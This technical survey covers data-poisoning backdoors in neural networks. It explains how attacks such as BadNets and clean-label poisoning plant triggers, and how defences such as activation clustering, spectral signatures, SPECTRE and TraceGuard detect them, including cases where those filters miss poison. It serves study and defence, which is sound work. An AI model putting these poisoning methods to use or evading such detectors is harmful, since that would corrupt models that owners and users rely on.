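# Data-poisoning backdoors in machine learning: theory, defences and limits

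## What a data-poisoning backdoor is

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs carrying a trigger, which is a pattern or condition that the attacker chooses and keeps secret. On all other inputs, the model behaves as its owner expects. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change what the trained model does, and it is a common way to plant a backdoor. The attacker does not need access to the model, because the victim creates the backdoor by training on the poisoned data in the ordinary way.

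Much of the research concerns classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "bird" or "ship" for a photograph. A neural-network classifier computes its answer from the input and a long list of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm uses a collection of examples, each an input paired with a label, and changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's answers fit the labels. The network can learn any pattern in the examples that lowers the loss. If a small yellow square always appears with the label "speed limit", the square is as good a clue to that label as the shape of the sign.

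### The BadNets attack

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the attack the form that later work treats as standard. The simplest network they attacked classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a public collection of small greyscale images. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which they had checked was dark in the original images. They copied randomly chosen training images, brightened that pixel in each copy, and gave the copies the label they wanted the trigger to produce. They then trained the network on the original images and the altered copies together.

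They ran the attack once for each of the 90 ways of turning one digit into another. On ordinary test images, the backdoored network's error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained one, and sometimes lower. On images with the lit pixel, the network failed to assign the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. An owner who tests such a network on held-out clean digits won't notice the backdoor, because none of those digits has the lit pixel.

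The second network attacked was a detector of US traffic signs. Its training data came from a set of 8,612 images, and the trigger was a sticker the size of a Post-it note showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. With each sticker, the network classified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, though a single photograph is only a demonstration. The backdoor was less well hidden here than with the digits. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the network without a backdoor, 89.3% with the square and 90.2% with the flower, but only 87.1% with the bomb. The bomb also lowered accuracy on clean speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 76.3%, which an owner with a good baseline might have noticed.

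*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) explains that such a crude manipulation works because the usual training algorithm gives more weight to examples that the network gets wrong. A stop sign with a sticker and the label "speed limit" is such an example. Only the sticker distinguishes it from correctly labelled stop signs, so the loss on it falls once the network reacts to the sticker. Gu and colleagues found signs of this inside their networks. In the digit networks, some filters in the first layer (small pattern detectors that slide across the image) appeared to do nothing except recognise the trigger. The traffic-sign network had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer fired only when the sticker was present.

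### How to measure an attack

Let $f$ be the trained classifier and $T(x)$ the input $x$ with the trigger applied. The attacker wants $f$ to assign triggered inputs to the target class $y_t$. The trigger rule is a function that returns 1 for an input that carries the trigger and 0 for any other. This rule is trivial when the trigger is a lit pixel, but the definition also allows more complex rules, such as one that detects a pair of glasses on a face.

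The poison share $\eta$ is the fraction of training examples that the attacker controls. An attacker who adds $m$ examples to $n$ clean ones controls a share $\eta = m/(n+m)$.

Two rates measure the outcome. Clean accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, and Tsipras and colleagues define it as

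$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,f(T(x)) = y_t \;\middle|\; y \neq y_t\,\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs $x$ with their true labels $y$. The condition after the bar excludes inputs that belong to the target class anyway. Without it, an honest classifier that ignored the trigger would still label marked birds as birds, and with ten equally common classes this alone would earn a "success rate" of about 10%.

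The attacker needs both rates to be high. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied face recognition with triggers such as a particular pair of glasses. They also checked secrecy, on the requirement that a different pair of glasses should produce the target label 0% of the time. Around 50 poisoned photographs in a training set of about 600,000 were enough for an attack success rate above 90%. That is an $\eta$ below 0.01%, far under the 10% at which Gu and colleagues reported success on digits. Researchers disagree about whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters more.

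### Attacks that resemble backdoors

Older poisoning attacks aimed to lower a model's overall accuracy. Against early spam filters, for instance, attackers supplied spam full of word sequences from legitimate mail until the filter began to block real messages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this availability poisoning. The model's owner can usually catch it by watching the ordinary performance figures, which a successful backdoor leaves almost unchanged. Targeted poisoning is harder to notice because it changes the model's answers on only a few test inputs, which the attacker picked in advance. It has no trigger, so the attacker cannot extend the effect to new inputs at will.

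Adversarial examples involve no tampering with training. The attacker takes a clean, trained model and computes a small change to an input that makes the model misclassify it. The change depends on the model and usually on that one input, whereas a backdoor attacker picks any convenient trigger and uses it on every input. A universal adversarial patch falls between the two, since it is a single pattern that fools a clean model on many inputs. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, describe it as a "ghost" backdoor that even a clean model has, but find that the attacker cannot choose what the patch looks like and that it usually succeeds much less often than a planted trigger.

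A backdoor attacker has to act twice, first by poisoning the training data and later by giving the finished model an input that contains the trigger. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no other attack in the literature requires control over both the training data and the model's input.

### Dirty-label and clean-label poisoning

The marked digits and stop signs above are dirty-label poison, meaning that their labels are wrong. Wrong labels can expose the attack. Tsipras and colleagues poisoned 100 of 50,000 training images in this way ($\eta$ = 0.2%), then trained a separate classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean and used it to rank the whole training set by loss. The roughly 300 images with the highest loss included only about 20 of the 100 poisoned ones, but a person looking at those 20 could see that the labels were wrong. Even a few plainly mislabelled images with the same odd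 mark in the corner may be enough to start an investigation.

Clean-label poisoning uses only examples whose labels look correct. Simply adding the trigger to images of the target class and leaving their labels alone mostly fails. Even at 25% poisoning, Tsipras and colleagues got an attack success rate above 50% for only one target class. A model can learn the label "bird" from the bird itself, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger. The attacker therefore needs images that a person still recognises as birds but whose content is hard for a network to learn from. Tsipras and colleagues made such images by altering the originals slightly, and the trained model relied on the trigger.

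Writers define clean-label attacks differently. Tsipras and colleagues call an attack clean-label if its labels would look right to a human. Vassilev and colleagues call it clean-label if the attacker has no control over the labels, as when someone submits a malicious file to a shared database and antivirus software labels it. In practice the two definitions mostly cover the same attacks, but their assumptions differ, because an attacker who can set labels and chooses plausible ones has more freedom than one who cannot set them.

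### What the attacker is able to do

Researchers grant backdoor attackers very different powers. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) starts with poisoned data and goes on to control of training and changes to a finished model, and *SoK* (2025), a study of how to evaluate backdoor defences, has a similar series of data, code and weights. In order of how directly the attacker acts on the model, the powers are these:

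1. Altering data. The attacker inserts or changes a share $\eta$ of the training examples, and the victim's own training does the rest.
2. Altering the training procedure. The attacker changes the code, the settings or the random numbers that training draws on. One known attack manipulates only the randomness in dropout, a routine step that switches off random parts of the network during training, and so damages the model's performance on chosen classes.
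3. Editing the weights. The attacker changes the numbers in the finished model, and needs no poisoned examples to do it.

Each power lets an attacker achieve everything the earlier ones allow. Someone who runs the training can swap the data, and someone who sets the weights can set them to whatever poisoned training would have produced. But this ranking by effect is a poor guide to how hard each power is to get. Gao and colleagues count poisoned code as the attack with the weakest assumptions, because a person who slips a flaw into a public software library needs no access to anyone's data or model.

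In the data-poisoning model, the attacker has only the first power, with a limit on $\eta$, and can present triggered inputs later. The model does not specify what the attacker knows. In Chen and colleagues, the attacker knows neither the victim's architecture nor its training data, while Tsipras and colleagues mostly assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the architecture and the training procedure.

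The founding example, *BadNets*, does not fit this model. Its attacker is the trainer, for instance a cloud service that trains a network for a customer or the publisher of a ready-made network, and has all three powers. In some of the digit attacks, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size and batch size before training would converge. In another experiment, a user retrained the backdoored US sign network on clean Swedish signs. To make the backdoor stronger after retraining, Gu and colleagues manually multiplied the weights feeding the trigger neurons. A factor of 20 lowered accuracy on marked Swedish signs from 61.6% to 45.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean ones from 74.9% to 68.3%. The setting in which an outsider slips in examples and the victim trains as usual comes from Chen and colleagues. When people call that setting "BadNets", the name refers to the method of adding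 a mark and a wrong label.

NIST's taxonomy distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning by what the attacker controls. In data poisoning, the attacker controls a subset of the training data and inserts or modifies samples, while in model poisoning the attacker controls the model and its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues see model poisoning mostly in federated learning, where many participants send model updates to a central server, and in supply chains, where a supplier may deliver a tampered model.

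The middle power has no class of its own in this scheme, and attacks near it are classified inconsistently. Vassilev and colleagues put the dropout attack under model poisoning, but they discuss malicious changes to a network's structure under backdoor poisoning, although these require access to the model's design or its training environment. TrojNN, which retrains a finished network on outside data containing a trigger, counts as model poisoning even though poisoned examples implant the backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, classifies attacks separately by the stage at which the backdoor enters and by the kind of labels. That seems better, since an attacker who edits weights directly uses no labels.

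### Learnability, capacity and spread

Theoretical work on poisoning starts from an account of learning without an attacker. In this account, each function in a class gives every input the label 0 or 1, and one of these functions, unknown to the learner, produced the labels. The class is PAC learnable (for "probably approximately correct") if, for every error level $\alpha$ and failure probability $\delta$ above zero, there is a number $m$ such that a learner given $m$ random labelled examples returns, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a function that is wrong on at most a fraction $\alpha$ of new inputs. The same $m$ must work whatever distribution the inputs come from and whichever function in the class produced the labels.

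Thresholds on a line are the standard small example. Each function in this class has a cut-off $t$ and labels a number 1 if it is at least $t$, and 0 otherwise. A learner can place its own cut-off at the smallest example labelled 1, so all its mistakes lie between the true cut-off $t$ and its own. It mislabels more than a fraction $\alpha$ of inputs only if none of the $m$ examples fell in a stretch just above $t$ that holds at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the distribution. This happens with probability at most $(1-\alpha)^m \le e^{-\alpha m}$, so $m \ge \ln(1/\delta)/\alpha$ examples are enough to keep the probability at or below $\delta$, which means 300 examples for 1% error with 95% confidence.

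The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) measures how flexible a class is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1. They can give a single point either label, but with two points, no threshold can assign 1 to the smaller number and 0 to the larger. Straight lines in a plane have VC dimension 3. A class of two-label functions is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples needed to learn it grows in proportion to that dimension.

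The flexibility of the model class also matters to an attacker. To change a threshold's answer on one large number from 1 to 0, the attacker has to move the threshold above that number, which also changes the answer on every number it passes. The attacker therefore can't create an exception in this class without affecting ordinary inputs.

The remaining tool describes a cloud of points. At any chosen layer, a network turns an input into a list of activations, which is a vector $v$, so $n$ inputs give $n$ points in a space that may have hundreds of dimensions. With $\mu$ for their average, the covariance matrix is

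$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (v_i-\mu)(v_i-\mu)^{\top}.$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how widely the points spread along each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. For a unit vector $u$, $u^{\top}\Sigma u$ is the variance of the points along the direction of $u$. The top eigenvector of $\Sigma$ is the direction in which this variance is largest, which is the long axis of the cloud of points, and its eigenvalue is the variance there. For the four points (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the variance is 4.5 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second, so the top eigenvector lies along the first. A small group of points far from the rest, all on the same side, stretches the cloud in its own direction. If the group is large enough or far enough away, the long axis turns towards it.

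## Detecting poisoned examples from the network's internal representations

A backdoor works only if the network responds to the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a single altered pixel, meant to make the network classify trucks as deer. That pixel is one of about a thousand in the raw image, and it hardly changes how far the image lies from other pictures of trucks. Near the network's output, however, the pixel's effect has to outweigh the effect of the truck itself. The training that creates the backdoor therefore amplifies the signal that the poisoned examples share, which gives a defender a much better chance of finding them by examining activations instead of pixels.

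The procedure needs no clean reference data. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, runs the training examples through it, and records each example's learned representation, which is the vector of activations at a chosen layer. Within each class, the defender looks for a group whose representations differ from the rest, deletes it, and trains a second network on the remaining data. The first network has the backdoor, but it is used only to find poisoned examples and is never deployed. The method assumes latent separability, meaning that the poisoned and clean examples of a class form distinct groups in the learned representation. Later attacks break that assumption, and some theorists object that any such filter must make a similar one.

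Two groups proposed versions of this method in 2018, and both tested whether it would also work on raw inputs. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) tried to separate poisoned from clean MNIST digits by clustering the pixel values. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who attacked face recognition.) With 10% of each class poisoned, they sorted 58.6% of the images correctly, while calling every image clean would have scored 90%. With 33% poisoned, they sorted 90.8% correctly. Clustering the activations gave nearly 100% at both levels. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) applied their filter directly to colour photographs. The signal was too weak to use, even after they switched off the random flips and shifts that move the trigger around during training.

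### Activation clustering

A backdoored network classifies both a stop sign with a sticker and a genuine speed-limit sign as speed-limit signs, but for different reasons. It detects the features of a speed-limit sign in the genuine example, and the features of a stop sign together with the sticker in the poisoned one. Chen and colleagues expected this difference to appear in the last hidden layer, just before the network's output.

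They take that layer's activations for every training example and group them by class. (Adding earlier layers made detection worse on MNIST, perhaps because those layers respond to low-level features that have little to do with the poison.) Distances become uninformative in spaces with very many dimensions, so they next reduce each vector to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently. This worked better for them than principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the top eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. Six or fourteen numbers worked about as well as ten.

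The k-means algorithm with k = 2 then splits each class into two clusters. It starts with two centres, assigns every point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. K-means always produces two clusters, even when the class contains no poison, so the defender still has to decide whether either is poisoned. Chen and colleagues propose three tests for this.

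The test that requires the most computation is exclusionary reclassification. The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster, then uses it to classify the examples in that cluster. Let $l$ be the number of examples that the new network assigns to their given label, and $p$ the number it assigns to the most common other class. The new network should assign most clean examples to their given label, but most poisoned ones to the class they came from, since it has not learned the trigger. If $l/p$ is below 1, the defender treats the cluster as poisoned.

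Another test, which needs less computation, compares the sizes of the two clusters. If an attacker can have poisoned at most some fraction of a class, a cluster containing no more than that fraction of the class is suspicious, because clean classes tend to split roughly in half. The remaining test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to those in the other cluster. The score is the average of $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$ over all points, so it is close to 1 for two compact, distant clusters and close to 0 when a single group of points has been split arbitrarily.

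They tried the method on three datasets, all with dirty-label poison:

- On MNIST, the trigger was a pattern of inverted pixels in one corner, and each digit took the label of the next one up. With 10% of every class poisoned, the clustering put 99.97% of the images on the correct side.
- On LISA, a set of US traffic signs cut from dashboard video, stop signs with a yellow note became speed-limit signs. The clustering made no mistakes at 15% or 33% poisoning.
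- On film reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes, the attacker added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The clustering again made no mistakes, at 10% poisoning.

A class containing several natural varieties could in principle defeat the method, because k-means might separate those varieties instead of the poison. When Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, the clustering was still 99.9% accurate. They suggest that a backdoored network doesn't need to distinguish 7s from 8s if both carry the same label, but must still distinguish 4s from 7s to classify clean digits correctly. In their plots, the poisoned activations lie near those of the class they came from.

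The tests for deciding whether a cluster was poisoned were less consistent. Exclusionary reclassification separated poisoned clusters from clean ones clearly. Over ten classes, the ratio $l/p$ was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones. The size test works when the poison is a small minority, but size alone can't distinguish the clean 4s in MNIST, which split 30 to 70, from a class of warning signs with 30% poison, which split 29 to 71. The silhouette score was usually at least 0.15 for poisoned classes and never above 0.11 for clean ones, but the same warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

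Exclusionary reclassification also reveals the original classes of the poisoned examples. The defender can then restore the correct labels and train the existing network a little longer on those examples only, instead of deleting them and retraining from scratch. With 33% poisoning on MNIST, this took 14 passes through the corrected examples, compared with 80 passes through the full data for retraining. Test error on a mixture of clean and poisoned digits fell from 31–35% per class to at most 1.6%.

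These figures come from heavily poisoned data. On the traffic signs, Chen and colleagues could not plant a backdoor with 10% or less of the class poisoned, so the clustering was not tested on a small poisoned group there. Their explanation also depends on the poisoned examples having come from another class, and clean-label poison has no such class to lie near or revert to.

### Spectral signatures

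Tran and colleagues skip the clustering and look for a single direction in which a few examples lie far from the rest. They assume that the defender knows an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples. Their algorithm is short:

1. Train a network on all the data.
2. For each class, compute the learned representation of every example and subtract the class average.
3. Find the top singular vector $v$ of the resulting matrix, which is the long axis of the cloud of points.
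4. Score each example by its squared projection on that axis, $\tau_i = \big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$, where $r_i$ is its representation and $\bar r$ the average.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisons.
6. Train a new network from a random start on what is left.

The filter examines one class at a time, so the $\eta$ that matters is the poison share within the target class. This is much larger than the share of the whole training set. CIFAR-10, a public collection of small colour photographs, has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. An attacker who adds 250 marked planes with the label "bird" controls 4.8% of the bird class but only 0.5% of the set. (Tran and colleagues call this 5%, counting against the 5,000 clean images.)

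#### When the long axis exposes the poison

Let $D$ be the distribution of clean representations in a class and $W$ the distribution of poisoned ones, with means $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$. Neither has variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. The defender sees the mixture $F = (1-\eta)D + \eta W$ with $\eta < 1/2$, whose mean is $\mu_F$ and whose covariance has top eigenvector $v$. The two distributions are spectrally separable if there is a threshold $t > 0$ such that

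$$\Pr_{X\sim D}\big[\,|\langle X-\mu_F, v\rangle| > t\,\big] < \eta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{X\sim W}\big[\,|\langle X-\mu_F, v\rangle| < t\,\big] < \eta .$$

A defender who deletes everything beyond $t$ then removes nearly all the poison and loses less than a fraction $\eta$ of the clean data. Write $\Delta = \mu_D - \mu_W$ for the gap between the means. Lemma 3.1 of Tran and colleagues states that a large enough gap guarantees separability:

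$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\eta}.$$

The proof starts from the covariance of the mixture, which has three parts:

$$\Sigma_F = (1-\eta)\Sigma_D + \eta\Sigma_W + \eta(1-\eta)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

The first two terms are the spread within each group. The last is the spread due to the difference between the groups' centres. It has rank one, so it adds variance only along $\Delta$.

Along the direction of $\Delta$, the mixture has a variance of at least $\eta(1-\eta)\|\Delta\|^2$. Since $v$ is the direction of largest variance, the variance along $v$ must be at least as large. But the two within-group terms contribute at most $\sigma^2$ along any direction, so

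$$\eta(1-\eta)\|\Delta\|^2 \;\le\; \sigma^2 + \eta(1-\eta)\langle v,\Delta\rangle^2 .$$

By assumption $\sigma^2 \le \eta\|\Delta\|^2/6$, and substituting this gives $\langle v,\Delta\rangle^2 \ge \tfrac{2}{3}\|\Delta\|^2$. The long axis therefore points mostly along the line between the two centres, and the centres are at least $2\sigma/\sqrt{\eta}$ apart along it. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with finite variance, at most a fraction $\eta$ of either group lies more than $\sigma/\sqrt{\eta}$ from its own centre. The groups therefore barely overlap, and the threshold goes between them.

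Tran and colleagues call their constants somewhat arbitrary, and the 6 is large enough only when $\eta$ is small. The score measures distance from the common mean, which the poisoned examples shift towards themselves. With that shift included, the argument above works with a constant of 6 only up to an $\eta$ of about 5%, and at 10% it needs about 7.4. When $\eta$ is near one half, a gap of this size can't be enough, because both groups are then about equally far from the common mean.

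As stated, the lemma requires a gap of $\sqrt{6/\eta}\,\sigma$, which is about 7.7σ at $\eta$ = 10%, 11σ at 5% and 24.5σ at 1%.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because Chebyshev's inequality covers the worst possible distribution and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance in every direction, although only some directions matter. The filter can therefore work with a much smaller gap, and it probably did in the original experiments. When Tran and colleagues added marked planes to the bird class, the average representation moved by 6.2. This shift equals $\eta\|\Delta\|$, so the gap was about 68 if there were 500 planes. For the 5,000 clean bird images, they report a top singular value of 1,194, which corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 17. The gap was then roughly $4\sigma$, about half of what the lemma requires at that share of poisoned images, yet the filter missed only 7 of the 500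 poisons in a plane-to-bird attack.

The lemma is also silent about training. It starts from two separated groups, and whether a network produces them is a question for experiments.

#### The CIFAR-10 experiments

The main experiments used a ResNet, a standard image network, and eight pairs of source and target classes. The triggers were a single pixel, an X or an L in a random place and colour. Tran and colleagues took the representation from the second-to-last residual unit, a late layer, because on average the filter removed the most poison there. A real defender wouldn't know which images were poisoned, so couldn't choose the layer this way, but the researchers report that many of the later layers worked.

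One of the harder cases was a plane-to-bird attack with 250 poisons, which had a 74.2% success rate before filtering. The filter removed 375 images from the bird class, of which 193 were poisons and about 182 were clean birds. The retraining data still contained 57 marked planes labelled "bird", but the attack success rate after retraining was only 2.0%, against 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. A filter can therefore miss some poisons and still work, as long as too few remain for the network to learn from.

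Removing the clean images had little effect on clean accuracy, which was 92.3% before the removal and 92.6% after it. As written, the algorithm removes the same number of images from every class, because the defender doesn't know which class is the target. This would also remove another 3,375 clean images from the nine classes without poison.

Most of the other attacks were easier to clean up. In the main selection of attacks, the filter left at most 7 of 500 poisoned examples, and after retraining the success rate was within a percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. In one attack on the "cat" class, the retrained network still classified 8.3% of triggered images as cats, but the clean-data network classified 8.0% of them as cats too. The largest excess in the fuller set of results was in an attack on the "deer" class, with a success rate of 2.6% after retraining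 and 1.1% for the clean-data network.

Tran and colleagues make conflicting statements about how much poison an attack needs. In their introduction, they write that 250 poisoned images, which they count as 5%, are enough to make the network misclassify more than 90% of triggered images. When describing the attacker, they put the success rate for the same number at close to 90%. In the evaluation, they treat a backdoor as planted at about 90% success, and write that 5% poisoning is not enough in their two illustrated examples but 10% is. For VGG, a second type of network, they tested only 10% poisoning because 5% often failed. The statements conflict because success varied between attacks. At 5% poisoning, it ranged from 74.2% to 99.8%, depending on the trigger and the classes.

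They also tested the filter on a naturally varied class, since a large spread among clean examples could hide the poisoned ones. They merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and added marked cars to it. The filter removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. When they instead labelled marked pets as cars, it left at most 6 poisoned images.

### SPECTRE and robust covariance

The filter checks only the direction in which the whole class varies most, and natural variation may determine that direction. Suppose a class's clean representations have variance 25 in one direction, perhaps because the backgrounds range from light to dark, and variance 1 in another. Poisoned examples make up 5% of the class and lie 5 units, or five clean standard deviations, away along the second direction. They raise the variance there from 1 to $1 + 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 25 \approx 2.2$, still far below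 25. The filter therefore scores examples by their backgrounds, which does not separate poisoned examples from clean ones.

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that this is usually the case. Its solution is to whiten the data, which means rescaling it so that the clean examples have variance 1 in every direction. In the example, whitening reduces the variance in the background direction from 25 to 1 and leaves the variance in the poisoned direction at 2.2, so the poisoned direction now has the largest variance.

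Whitening needs the covariance of the clean examples, but the defender has only a mixture of clean and poisoned ones. The mixture's ordinary covariance includes the variance that the poison adds, so whitening with it shrinks the direction that exposes the poison. SPECTRE instead uses a robust estimator, which stays accurate when an attacker has corrupted a small fraction of the points. The estimator searches for a quadratic function of the points whose variance is larger than any Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the measured covariance would allow. If one exists, a few extreme points must be responsible, so the estimator discards them, measures the covariance again, and repeats the search until no such function remains.

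In full, SPECTRE works on the representations of the target class in four steps:

1. Project them onto their top $k$ principal directions.
2. Estimate the mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ of the clean examples robustly.
3. Whiten every example, $\tilde h_i = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h_i - \hat\mu)$.
4. Score the whitened examples and remove those with the highest scores, again 1.5 times the assumed number of poisons.

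The scoring in the last step is a compromise. Squared length treats all directions alike, and squared projection on the top direction ignores all but one. Each fails on some attacks. With 500 single-pixel poisons, projection left 118 of them in the data and length left 3. With 62 poisons spread over three different pixels, length left 22 and projection left 5. The quantum entropy score (the name comes from the entropy term in a related optimisation problem) weights the directions by how much variance they have after whitening:

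$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^{\top} Q\, \tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2 - 1}\right),$$

where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of the whitened data. At $\alpha = 0$ this is the squared length, up to a constant, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches the squared projection. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha = 4$ throughout, which left none of the 500 poisons and 5 of the 62.

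The filter is sensitive to the number of dimensions $k$. One clean-label attack required a $k$ of at most 55, while a weak two-pixel attack required at least 85. With $k$ fixed at 20, the filter missed every poison in at least one attack. SPECTRE therefore tries many values. For each one, it removes the suspected poisons, whitens the data using the examples that remain, and computes the average score. It keeps the value with the highest average, because correctly identified poisons should lie far from the rest. This method caught 98.2% of the poisons on average, compared with 98.6% for the best $k$ chosen with knowledge of which examples were poisoned. Comparing the same average score across classes also identified the target class in every attack with a success rate above 33%.

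#### How much it improves on the earlier filters

Hayase and colleagues mostly used marked images of trucks labelled as deer. They tested a single-pixel trigger and two others meant to be harder to find. In the three-pixel attack, each poisoned training image carries one of three pixels, which spreads the poison over several directions. The attacker then applies all three pixels at once at test time. In the periodic attack, the trigger is a faint wave pattern across the whole image. The table gives attack success rates before and after each defence.

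| Attack | Poisons added | No defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 125 | 61.6% | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.0% |
| Periodic | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |
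| Periodic | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 88.9% | 0.0% |

In the single-pixel attack with 125 poisons, the spectral-signature filter removed about 187 clean images and none of the poisons, and the attack succeeded more often after filtering than before. SPECTRE removed 122 of the 125 poisons. It also did well on the clean-label attack that Turner, Tsipras and Mądry proposed in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. In one version with 125 poisons and an 84.3% success rate, SPECTRE found all 125, clustering found 17 and spectral signatures found 1.

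The comparison slightly disadvantages the older methods. The clustering baseline reduced dimensions with PCA, which Chen and colleagues had found inferior, and it could remove only a fixed number of examples, drawn at random from the more heavily poisoned cluster, although an oracle identified that cluster. The spectral signatures result at 250 poisons is harder to reconcile with the original work. Tran and colleagues defeated every 250-poison attack they report, but Hayase and colleagues removed only 103 of the 250 poisons with the same filter, and the backdoor survived. Hayase and colleagues took their single-pixel trigger from the original work but trained only one network per poisoned dataset, so chance may explain part of the difference. Even so, the older filter is much less dependable at 250 poisons than the original results suggest.

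The gain comes from the robust covariance. Against the 125 single-pixel poisons, the pipeline without whitening caught none, whitening with the ordinary covariance caught 51, and whitening with the robust covariance caught 124. (The other set of results, cited above, gives 122 for the same attack.) For the periodic attack with 250 poisons, the corresponding counts were 2, 105 and 248.

#### Where SPECTRE falls short

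In their abstract, Hayase and colleagues claim that SPECTRE completely removes the backdoor whenever the benchmark attacks succeed. Their supplementary results for other pairs of classes include exceptions. When the attacker labelled marked planes as trucks, using 500 poisons and three pixels, SPECTRE removed 374 of the poisons, but the attack still succeeded 57.6% of the time. With 125 marked dogs labelled as cats, SPECTRE found only one poison, and the success rate rose from 53.3% to 66.8%. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had already merged the clean and poisoned representations at an earlier layer, leaving nothing to separate at the layer SPECTRE examined.

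The theory behind SPECTRE also has gaps. SPECTRE cites a theorem guaranteeing that the estimator recovers the covariance of Gaussian data, but the theorem requires a number of examples that grows as $d^2/\eta^2$ in $d$ dimensions. The representations have 4,096 dimensions, and each class has about 5,000 images. Even after projection to 20 dimensions, $d^2/\eta^2$ is 160,000 at $\eta$ = 5%, before any constants. The finite-sample version of the spectral-signature lemma requires fewer examples, but the number still grows at least in proportion to $d/\eta$, which is about 80,000 for the full 4,096 dimensions. Neither guarantee covers the experiments, so the evidence for both filters is how well they performed.

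In *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) prove that, in a simplified setting, a defence built on SPECTRE prevents the network from learning the backdoor. They claim this is the first theoretical justification for using robust covariance estimation against backdoors.

### Leftover poison and unknown poison counts

The plane-to-bird case showed that a network can tolerate a few dozen missed poisons if it trains once and stops. Wang and colleagues studied federated systems that keep training as new data arrive, which lets missed poisons accumulate. They compared SPECTRE with a range of other defences while an attacker controlled 3% of the participants training a network on handwritten characters. They observed what they call backdoor leakage: over 12,000 rounds, the attack success rate approached 100% under every defence,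 though most slowly under SPECTRE.

They get round this by combining filtering with early stopping. When 3% of participants were malicious, the network learned the ordinary task well before the backdoor, reaching 99% accuracy while the attack still succeeded no more than 1% of the time. When 25% were malicious, it learned the backdoor first. A filter that lowers the effective share of malicious participants therefore delays the backdoor, so the defender can stop training before the network learns it. Their system trains a second network this way, from scratch whenever the data change, and uses it only when the main network predicts the suspected target class.

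All three filters are also awkward to use because the defender must first train a complete network on the poisoned data. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE need an estimate of the number of poisons as well. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) drops both requirements for image-text datasets. It computes representations with public pretrained networks, so it can't rely on the victim's network having learned to amplify a trigger. Instead, it looks for traces of the influence that a small group of examples must have to teach a large model anything. The examples in such a group have to repeat something, such as a phrase or an association between one kind of image and another kind of text, and they have to push the model in the same direction.

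TraceGuard computes six features for each image-caption pair. One measures how closely the caption resembles those of the most similar images. Another measures how often the caption's most common short phrase appears across the collection. Rare but innocent examples can look odd on any one measure, so TraceGuard builds five rankings from these features and counts how many place an example near the top. It then decides how much to remove by looking for a point in the ordering where agreement between the rankings drops off.

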